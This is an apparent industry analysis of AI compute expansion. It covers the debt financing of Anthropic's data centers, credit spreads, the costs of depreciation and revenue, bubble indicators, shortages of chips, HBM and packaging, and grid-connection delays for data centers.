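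### How Anthropic's expansion raised $50 billion

Frontier labs have no search or online retail business to pay for their computing power, so they are a harder test of lenders' willingness to fund it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the financing of Anthropic's $50 billion plan for American data centers. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue when it announced the plan. Epoch found nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the expansion, in two parts.

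The larger part pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the racks, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. The lenders, led by funds that Apollo manages, committed $34.5 billion but release it in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount they have lent stays roughly in line with the value of the equipment they could seize. The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches.

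| Tranche | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom, which benefits when Google deploys more TPUs, guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders get paid only after the A lenders, and have to rely on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the racks. The B lenders' rate is 2.75 percentage points higher than the A2 lenders', but this gap overstates the value of the guarantee, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

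The second part pays for buildings. Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the data-center operator Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, project companies of the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Epoch thinks this fairly high rate reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support, which starts only when the leases start.

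Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Institutions lent on the strength of Anthropic's future payments, and the B lenders did so without Broadcom's protection. The conclusion is reasonable for 2026, but it depends heavily on the guarantors. Broadcom guarantees 87% of the TPU debt. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. On the same terms, that would require up to $580 billion of guarantees, although Broadcom's exposure to each deal shrinks as the lab pays its rent. Later deals will probably have to rely much more on the labs' own credit.

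Anthropic's credit has improved since those loans. Its October prospectus listed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), and in November it sold shares to the public for the first time. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. But Anthropic also has seven computing contracts that total $630 billion, and it can't cancel about 70% of that. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, more than $70 billion of its computing commitments fall due within 12 months, about as much as its current annual revenue.

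### Whether capital is the main constraint

Some people in the industry think investors are close to their limit. St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) write in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* that the available capacity for risk has "potentially reached its limits" and could shrink. The remark is notable because they work at Microsoft, but their paper is about using GPUs more efficiently and has no data on investors. The Information's sponsored panel supports this view less than its headline suggests, because a CoreWeave executive on the panel said that markets would always have money for projects with contracts from investment-grade customers.

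Bond prices are better evidence. The riskier lenders consider a borrower, the wider the spread they demand, meaning the extra yield over a safe benchmark such as government debt. A Reuters analysis in CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* compared spreads in early December 2026 with those three months earlier.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread (percentage points) |
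|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-center projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 5.57 |

Lenders are still financing AI, but they are distinguishing companies with large existing earnings from those that need future AI revenue to repay their debts. They also consider who leases a data center. Spreads rose by 0.61 points for a data-center owner that leases to Amazon, and by 2.90 points for a campus leased to CoreWeave. Oracle and SpaceX still have investment-grade ratings, but their bonds trade more like those of companies several grades lower, according to an L&G fund manager in UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech's AI debt more closely*.

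CoreWeave's unsecured bonds now yield about 17.5%, and the company plans to avoid unsecured borrowing through 2027. It expects to pay 7-7.5% on its next loan, because the lenders can take its Nvidia chips if it defaults. So even the weakest of these borrowers can still raise money, but only by giving lenders a claim on the hardware.

The strongest companies are limited by how much debt bond buyers will take. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Binge Hits a Wall* cites Maureen O'Connor, who runs the investment-grade debt syndicate at Wells Fargo, as saying that buyers start to resist when a single issue passes about $25 billion. It also reports that advisers recommend no more than two issues a year. If each of the five hyperscalers sold two $25 billion issues, they could raise about $250 billion a year. They had sold $279 billion of bonds in 2026 by early December. Another year at that level would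 cover the shortfall Brill and Bank of America expect in 2027, but not the $450 billion the hyperscalers would need if capex stayed on its 70% trend. The rest would have to come from SPVs, leases, cash reserves or new shares.

Shareholders are also getting less patient. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% after its October results, and the four largest buyers lost a combined total of nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. When its share price is lower, a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money.

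A shortage of capital already constrains Oracle, CoreWeave and projects with late delivery dates. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can probably finance the spending that analysts expect for 2027. Spending far more than that looks difficult unless revenue grows much faster.

### A revenue test

Whether investors keep paying depends in the end on whether customers pay enough for what the equipment produces. A rough test is to take $1 trillion of capex and ask how much it costs per year of use. In the third quarter Alphabet put about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking, which it generally writes off over six years. The other 35% went into data centers, whose parts last from seven to 40 years. Twenty years is a reasonable average to assume for these. Annual depreciation is then:

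$650 billion ÷ 6 + $350 billion ÷ 20 = about $126 billion

If servers last only three years, the figure rises to about $234 billion.

Running the equipment costs less than buying it. At about $50 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys 20 gigawatts, and the electricity prices used earlier imply a bill of $12-26 billion a year. The table assumes $30 billion a year for electricity, staff and repairs. It also assumes a 6% financing cost on the full $1 trillion, a slightly higher rate than the A2 lenders charge on Anthropic's TPUs. This is the financing cost for the first year, and it falls as the owner pays off the investment.

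| Annual cost of $1 trillion of capex ($ billion) | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 126 | 234 |
| Operating costs | 30 | 30 |
| Financing | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 216 | 324 |

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). About $17 billion of that came in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February. If it now matches Anthropic's, the two labs together bring in about $135 billion a year, well short of $216 billion.

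The labs also have costs besides computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $8.95 billion on computing, but still made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. To break even, it would have needed about $1.90 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. If labs with that same ratio had to pay the whole $216 billion, they would need about $410 billion from customers, three times what Anthropic and OpenAI would earn together on the assumption above.

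But the labs use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so they shouldn't have to pay for all of it. Cloud revenue covers more of the market. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud took in about $110 billion in the third quarter. Yicai's growth figures imply that this was $39 billion more than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. This increase can't be added to the labs' revenue, because the labs are among the largest cloud customers. Some of the growth came from ordinary cloud computing and from Google's sales of TPU hardware.

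The three companies behind those clouds spent $338 billion on capex in 2025. At the rates in the table, a year's use of everything they bought costs about $73 billion with six-year servers, or $109 billion with three-year servers. The growth in cloud revenue exceeds both figures, so the 2025 spending seems to be paying for itself, even allowing generously for growth unrelated to AI. Spending of $1 trillion a year would be much harder to pay for. Each year's purchases would need roughly $216 billion of new annual revenue with six-year servers, nearly 40% more than the three clouds are adding now. With three-year servers, they would need about twice what the clouds are adding now. Advertising can supply part of this revenue, since Meta uses its computing power mainly to sell more effective ads and rents out little of it.

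The annual cost depends more on how long the servers last than on the interest rate. Halving their life from six years to three adds $108 billion a year, as much as raising the cost of financing from 6% to almost 17%. The CoreWeave executive says Nvidia's A100 and V100 chips, one and two generations older than Hopper, still earn strong returns well past their expected lifespan. His company depends on that being true, but the high rents for old Hopper chips support his claim for now. Those rents might fall when the shortage ends and old chips have to compete with new ones that do far more work per watt.

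The other crucial assumption is that revenue keeps growing. Depreciation accumulates because each year's new equipment adds to the depreciation on equipment already in use. Analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend $5.3 trillion by 2030, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). If three-quarters of that goes to AI, the share St. Amant and colleagues cite for 2026, depreciation alone on the equipment will be about $500 billion a year.

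### Whether this is a bubble

An investment boom becomes a bubble when people keep building because they expect returns that the assets can't produce. S&P Global divides capital spending cycles into build, stretch, overshoot and digest phases. Overshoot begins when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Nobody can observe that return directly while the equipment is new, so the debate over whether AI investment is a bubble is mostly about indirect signs.

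One worrying sign is the number of deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. In October, Nvidia and AMD agreed to buy a combined $4 billion of new Meta shares. Earlier in the year, Meta had signed chip contracts worth about $50 billion with Nvidia and $60 billion with AMD, and the AMD contract gave Meta the right to acquire roughly 10% of AMD. Nvidia has taken part in 121 investment rounds in 2026, up from 13 in all of 2022, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta*. Nvidia was also due to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the November offering. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it.

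Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because a supplier that pays for its customer's purchases is reporting its own money as revenue. How much this matters depends on the share of the purchase that the supplier funds. The $4 billion is under 4% of Meta's two chip contracts, and Meta could easily have bought the chips without it. Broadcom's guarantee of most of Anthropic's TPU debt is more serious, because the purchase might not have happened on that scale without it. Investors seem to agree, since Broadcom had the highest median bond spread among five large chipmakers that Reuters examined.

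Circular ownership can also distort profits. Alphabet's net profit fell by about 25% in the third quarter, mainly because its holdings in other companies lost value. When such holdings gain value, they can raise reported profits without bringing in any cash.

People who doubt that this is a bubble usually start with revenue. Anthropic's grew about 14-fold in a year. In the second quarter it took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing, up from just under 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025. (Its reported loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year came mostly from an accounting charge caused by its rising valuation.) Growth on that scale is strong evidence that people want the product. Growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), although revenue still rose by over 40% from the previous quarter. Five customers supply about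 a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

Order backlogs are less reassuring. Microsoft's $677 billion of customer commitments is real contractual demand, but the largest AI contracts come from labs that can't yet pay for them out of current revenue. Anthropic's non-cancellable commitments, for example, are part of its suppliers' backlogs. If Anthropic stopped growing, it couldn't pay those suppliers, even if a court enforced the contracts. Backlogs are good evidence when the customers are established companies with other income, but much weaker if the customers can pay only when their own forecasts come true.

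S&P Global's comparison with the dot-com boom gives the hyperscalers a better defense, because companies entered this boom in a far stronger financial position. In 2021, S&P 500 companies held cash equal to 3.3 times their annual capex, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak. But S&P Global also finds that investment, measured as capex relative to depreciation, is more intense now than at that peak and much more concentrated. Brill adds that hyperscaler debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization have grown by $323 billion. That is little borrowing for the extra earnings, but this measure of earnings excludes depreciation, the cost that an AI data center has to recover.

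S&P Global's dot-com comparison, published in September before the third-quarter results, said the main risk was that companies would switch from cash to debt before returns had justified the spending. That shift is now well under way. The four largest buyers could survive even if returns from AI were severely disappointing. Their shareholders would suffer heavy write-downs, but the companies would still have their other businesses, such as Amazon's retail and Alphabet's advertising. The dot-com comparison fits CoreWeave and the single-tenant data-center projects much better, because repayment of their loans depends on AI demand that does not yet exist.

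## Chips, memory and packaging

More money adds AI computing power only if manufacturers can make more chips. TSMC makes most of the processor dies and does most of the advanced packaging, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Dies, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the worst shortage has moved from packaging to memory and may now be spreading to dies.

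### How an AI chip is made

A processor starts as part of a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon on which a chip factory (a fab) builds many copies of the same die. The fab prints the circuits layer by layer, projecting patterns of light onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. TSMC and the big memory makers all buy from ASML.

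Manufacturers label each generation of manufacturing process, or node, in nanometers, though the label no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, and Rubin uses 3 nm. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the price of a wafer at about $17,500 for 5 nm and $20,000 for 3 nm. At these advanced nodes, 50-85% of the dies on a wafer typically work. The proportion is lower for larger dies, which are more likely to contain a defect.

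HBM comes from different fabs than the processors do. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it by stacking dies of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of computers. Each generation of AI chip tends to need more HBM. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, while the B300, a late Blackwell chip, has 288.

TSMC then joins the parts in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. If this step fails, the dies and memory already attached are lost too. Epoch estimates the success rate at 95-99% for the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the more complex version that Blackwell needs.

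The finished package sits on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the server's main circuit board. Companies such as Ibiden and Unimicron make substrates. Amkor and SPIL do some of the packaging, and KYEC tests chips. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks.

### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Epoch has estimated what share of the world's supply of each component went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips. It used their sales and inventories to work out how many chips they made, allowing for the weeks between manufacture and sale. It then multiplied those numbers by the wafers, packaging and memory each chip needs, and compared the results with its estimates of global supply.

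| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS capacity | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| October-December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| January-March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| October-December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded it from 35,000-40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000-75,000 a year later, and packaging became easier to get.

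Memory became scarcer as Blackwell replaced Hopper, because each new chip used much more of it. Nvidia's HBM purchases nearly tripled in 2025, to about $24 billion, while the whole HBM market only doubled, to $35 billion. The four designers' share also rose because American export controls shut out Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled HBM in December 2024. Their exclusion would have made memory easier for American companies to get, so the rise in the four designers' share somewhat exaggerates how much the market tightened.

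The largest AI chip designers' high share of HBM purchases doesn't prove there is a shortage, because almost all HBM goes into AI chips and they would buy most of it even in a glut. The quarterly figures are also rough, and the one for late 2025 depends heavily on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory. Buyers' behavior is better evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported in May that all three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out. Major customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the ASML machines to equip them.

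### Why processor dies were easier to get

In 2025, the four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. (Assuming a shorter delay between making the die and selling the chip, Epoch AI estimates 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic.) Most of the other wafers went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four designers used for AI chips.

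TSMC's advanced fabs were busy too, but an AI chip designer that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker for them instead of waiting for TSMC to build a fab. For packaging and HBM, almost all the buyers left to outbid were other AI chip designers.

The four designers could also easily afford to pay more for wafers. Logic wafers cost them $7 billion in 2025, about 13% of their spending on chip components, so if TSMC had doubled its wafer prices, their component costs would have risen by only about 13%. Most phone makers would have found a doubling of wafer prices much harder to absorb.

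This advantage weakens as AI chips move from 5 nm to 3 nm, because there are far fewer 3 nm wafers. Epoch estimates that the world produced about 1.4 million in 2025, compared with 2.4 million at 5 nm. The four designers used roughly 380,000 wafers of both kinds, or 10% of the combined total. If all of those had been 3 nm wafers, they would have made up 27% of the 3 nm supply. Doubling that number would take more than half the supply, and the designers would have to displace very large customers such as Apple to get it.

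High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips but also other processors, supplied 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21% from smartphones, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The 3 nm process overtook 5 nm during the year to become the company's largest source of wafer revenue, udn reported.

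TSMC's management already saw its own wafers as the main bottleneck for AI in January 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. It said the big cloud companies had planned their electricity supply five or six years in advance. Microsoft had complained only a few months earlier that it had chips it couldn't plug in. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but they could both be true, since other companies had power and not enough chips.

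More 3 nm wafers can become available without a new fab, because TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm equipment and phone makers will free some 3 nm capacity as they move to 2 nm. TSMC expects to more than double its annual 2 nm capacity in 2027. Samsung also makes advanced processors for other companies, but demand for its processes below 8 nm exceeds its capacity, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung's record $80.4B Q3 profit fails to impress investors*.

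### What the components cost

Epoch estimates that the four designers' spending on chip components more than doubled in 2025. The table is in billions of dollars.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Logic wafers | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Other parts of the chip package and board | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 |

HBM accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. Its share of the total rose from 55% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, and was about two-thirds by the end of that year.

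These amounts are small compared with the investment that depends on them. The combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2025 was 13 times what the four designers spent on HBM. A buyer facing such a shortage will pay almost any price for memory, because without it a much more expensive data center would have no chips.

Memory makers have raised their prices accordingly. SK Hynix shipped about 10% more DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while its average price rose more than 25%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue.

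The shortage has also spread to ordinary memory. Even Samsung, one of the main sellers of memory, made an operating loss in its mobile and networks business in the same quarter because of cost pressures, as Mathur reports in *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (2026). SK Hynix expects next year's higher HBM prices to narrow the gap between HBM and conventional DRAM, which implies that conventional DRAM has been more profitable. If so, AI companies may have to pay more for HBM to keep memory makers switching capacity to it.

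### What more money can buy

In the short run, higher spending mostly determines who gets the existing chips and memory, and at what price. Producing more takes new equipment and often new buildings. Packaging has been the cheapest part to expand. Packaging, testing, mask making and other items together account for only 10-20% of the $60-64 billion in capital spending TSMC plans for 2026, or about $6-13 billion, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Advanced logic accounts for 70-80%, or $42-51 billion.

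Customers can encourage suppliers to expand by promising to buy the output. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear purchases of memory, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). The table converts the fiscal-year schedule in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) into approximate calendar dates.

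| Period | Nvidia's supply commitments ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| November 2026-January 2027 | 69 |
| February 2027-January 2028 | 203 |
| February 2028-January 2029 | 92 |
| Later | 26 |
| Total | 390 |

The $203 billion is about what Nvidia needs for its planned sales. Its results and forecasts imply revenue of about $424 billion this fiscal year and, with the 75% growth it expects, $740 billion next year. At its forecast gross margin of 72-73%, the goods it sells next year would cost it $200-208 billion. So Nvidia seems to have reserved most of the supplies it needs to reach its forecast, although some of these purchases may go into inventory for later years. To grow much faster, it would have to secure more supplies.

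Additional supplies are evidently hard to find. In August, Nvidia forecast 70% growth. Over the next three months it made $111 billion of new commitments but raised the forecast by only five percentage points, or about $21 billion of sales. Many of the new commitments are for later years, so they should add more to growth after 2027.

A purchase commitment increases total supply only if it persuades a manufacturer to build capacity it would otherwise have considered too risky. If SK Hynix was going to run a fab at full capacity anyway, Nvidia's order only ensures that the memory goes to Nvidia and not to AMD or a phone maker. By making the commitment, Nvidia takes on the risk that it will owe its suppliers for components it can't sell.

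Nvidia has also said it could give suppliers prepayments or other financial help, but the largest hardly need the cash. SK Hynix (2026) ended September with 98.7 trillion won (about $74 billion) more cash than debt and plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. TSMC had $110 billion in cash and securities in June. For them, a customer's offer to finance a production line is valuable mainly because the customer would share the loss if demand disappeared. Prepayments may matter more to the smaller companies that test chips or make substrates.

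Equipment supply could also limit how quickly spending turns into output. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it prepares capacity with its equipment suppliers well in advance. That is reassuring about its existing plans, but suppliers might not be able to support a sudden decision to build twice as much, when memory makers would also want EUV machines.

### New factories and when they will produce

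TSMC is building about 20 fabs at once, compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. The main projects with announced dates are below. udn reported TSMC's dates in October 2026, and SK Hynix's are from the same month. Samsung's dates are from November 2025 and Micron's are from December 2025, so they may have changed.

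| Company | Project | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, South Korea: DRAM for HBM | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| TSMC | New fab in Tainan, Taiwan: 3 nm | First half of 2027 |
| Micron | First new fab in Idaho: DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| TSMC | Second fab in Arizona: 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin Phase 1, South Korea: memory | Full-scale operation in 2027 |
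| TSMC | Another new fab in Tainan: 3 nm | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC | Second fab in Japan: 3 nm | 2028 |
| Samsung | P5, South Korea: memory | Start of operation in 2028 |
| Micron | Second new fab in Idaho: DRAM | End of 2028 |

Only M15X can make much difference before 2027. The other fabs will also take time to reach full output after they open.

Samsung is increasing its chip division's capital spending by 62% in 2026, to 76.8 trillion won ($57.5 billion), and plans another sharp increase in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). SK Hynix also expects to invest significantly more in 2027. Analysts' average forecast for TSMC's capital spending in 2027 is $75 billion, and UBS expects $90 billion. But TSMC is behind schedule on its 2026 budget. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months and would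 have to raise its quarterly spending by at least 40% in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its budget range.

Packaging doesn't need the same kind of fab as chipmaking. Analysts' estimates collected by Epoch put CoWoS capacity at 90,000-110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, roughly 40% more than a year earlier. The number of chips may grow more slowly than capacity, because packages are getting larger and fewer fit on a wafer. TSMC plans a version for 2028 that is about two and a half times the area of its current 5.5-reticle package and holds up to 20 HBM stacks. (A reticle is the area a lithography machine can expose at once.) Each of these larger packages should also provide more computing power.

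### How long the shortages may last

Packaging will probably be the first of the three to stop limiting AI chip production. Capacity was still short in July, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), but TSMC has shown it can nearly double its packaging capacity in a year. Intel and specialist packaging companies also offer alternatives. TSMC welcomes some of this competition, because customers that can get their chips packaged elsewhere can buy more wafers from TSMC.

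The memory shortage looks likely to last much longer. In May, Epoch reported expectations that it would continue through 2027. Samsung now expects a tight market through at least 2028, and SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. SK Hynix also says customers want twice as much HBM as it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).

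Samsung and SK Hynix both benefit when investors expect a long shortage. Samsung's shares fell after its October results, partly because its outlook was less optimistic than SK Hynix's. SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, but it is counting demand it is still discussing with customers as well as signed contracts. The signed contracts cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers who fear a shortage may also ask for more than they need.

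Memory supply is still likely to be tight through 2028, because most of the new fabs won't reach high output before then and newer HBM uses more manufacturing capacity. Samsung says future generations will have larger dies and more metal layers, so a fab will get fewer dies from each wafer and take longer to make them. A shortage lasting until 2030 is much less certain, because it depends on AI spending continuing to grow after these fabs open.

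The supply of 3 nm logic chips will probably be tightest between now and early 2028. TSMC has two new 3 nm fabs due in 2027 and two more in 2028, and it can keep converting older equipment in the meantime. If AI demand continues to double, it could absorb all of the added capacity, but TSMC's growing 2 nm capacity should relieve some of the pressure on 3 nm.

Manufacturers could end these shortages sooner by building faster, but losses after earlier booms have made them cautious. In 2023, when phone and PC makers had too much memory in stock, SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won and Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won. A memory maker that builds too little can still sell everything it produces at a high price, but if it builds too much, prices collapse for its entire output and it has to keep paying for fabs it doesn't need.

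SK Hynix therefore reviews its customers' finances, and whether they can get the other supplies they need, before it decides how much to build. It also reserves the right to change the size and timing of its investments. Its contracts typically last five years and let prices move only within an agreed range, which limits how far they can fall. Samsung wants similar long-term contracts to cover 60-70% of its capacity by 2030. These contracts make it safer to expand, as long as customers honor them.

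TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the company was also planning cautiously for 2027, although demand for AI chips far exceeded supply (Exame, *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA*, 2026). He was worried about consumer electronics, where expensive components were hurting sales. AI's demand for memory is one reason those components are expensive, so the AI boom is hurting some of TSMC's other customers.

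### Dependence on Taiwan and South Korea

TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for logic chips at 5 nm and below. Most of that capacity is in Taiwan, as is most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. SK Hynix has nearly half of the HBM market, and its two competitors are Samsung, which is also South Korean, and Micron, which is American but makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. An earthquake, a blockade or a long power failure in Taiwan could therefore stop most of the world's production of AI chips, and a disruption in South Korea could leave TSMC without enough memory to package with its dies.

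Existing data centers would keep running, but the stock of AI computing power would almost stop growing. That stock tripled in 2025, so losing a year of production would be a major setback. Other manufacturers couldn't quickly replace the lost production, because even one with an empty fab would need months or years to adapt a chip's design to its own process.

New fabs abroad will reduce this dependence only slowly. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, including several packaging plants, but has no fixed schedule for most of it. The company is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, more than in all other countries combined. Production abroad costs more, and TSMC expects this to reduce its gross margin by 2-3 percentage points at first and 3-4 points later. The Arizona plants will eventually be able to make and package processors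 without sending them to Taiwan, but they will still need HBM, most of which comes from South Korea.

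## Electricity and data-center construction

AI chips need a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them, and the electricity often takes the longest to get. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, getting power to a new site can take up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Developers have responded by moving to places with shorter waits, such as Texas, and by building their own power plants.

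### What a site needs

The land needs room for the data halls, cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, and should preferably be near a high-voltage line. A site that generates its own power usually needs a gas pipeline too. The developer also has to get building, water and air-quality permits. Even a site that takes all its electricity from the grid normally needs an air permit, because its backup generators burn diesel, as Epoch AI explains.

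A data center's substation contains transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level the site can use. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute DRI, puts the wait for a transformer at four to five years, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom. Transformers are a small part of a site's cost, but the site can't operate without them.

Evaporative cooling towers use less electricity than air-cooled chillers but consume water, which makes them contentious in dry places.

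Construction takes large numbers of electricians, pipefitters and other skilled workers, and a remote site has to bring many of them in. Rents have risen by nearly 50% in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs a large campus for OpenAI, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026). The influx of workers is probably one reason.

### A grid connection, step by step

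The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, introduced a new process in 2026 for customers that want 75 megawatts or more. A request goes through roughly these steps:

1. The developer applies through the local transmission company. Under a 2025 state law, it must prove that it controls the site and disclose any duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas.
2. It puts up financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).
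3. ERCOT classifies the request and tells the transmission company how the study will treat it.
4. ERCOT studies a whole batch of requests together, to decide how much power each project can have. It calls the first of these studies Batch Zero.
5. The developer pays for most of the grid upgrades it needs, and the transmission company orders the equipment and builds the lines and substation.
6. The site starts drawing power, on the condition that ERCOT can cut it off in an emergency.

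Most of the waiting happens during the study and the construction. ERCOT can't easily tell one developer how much power is available without knowing which other developers will build. Construction can then take years. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies.

Speculative requests make the study much harder. ERCOT has requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers, but its grid has never supplied more than 91 gigawatts, a record set in July (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Texas's chief utility regulator, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

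Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for discounting such numbers. The institute expects developers to build half of all proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned power, so only about 25% of the planned capacity gets used. At that rate, Texas would still have about 107 gigawatts of data centers, more than the state's record demand. The share of the Texas queue that gets used must be much lower, probably because one project can appear in the queue several times.

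The security deposit should discourage some speculation, but $50 million is less than 0.2% of the cost of a gigawatt site. Draft rules would make withdrawal more expensive, because a developer that dropped out would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of the remaining deposit, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Regulators may soften this penalty, since they also want weak projects to leave the queue.

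### Ways around the wait

On-site gas turbines are the most common alternative to a grid connection. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how xAI used them to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. xAI rented portable generators, which cost much more to run than a large power plant. Companies that want to buy new turbines have to wait. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, entered 2026 with about 83 gigawatts of orders and reserved production slots, roughly four years of output at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach by mid-2026. CSIS estimated that a project ordering its turbines in 2025 was unlikely to have power before 2030.

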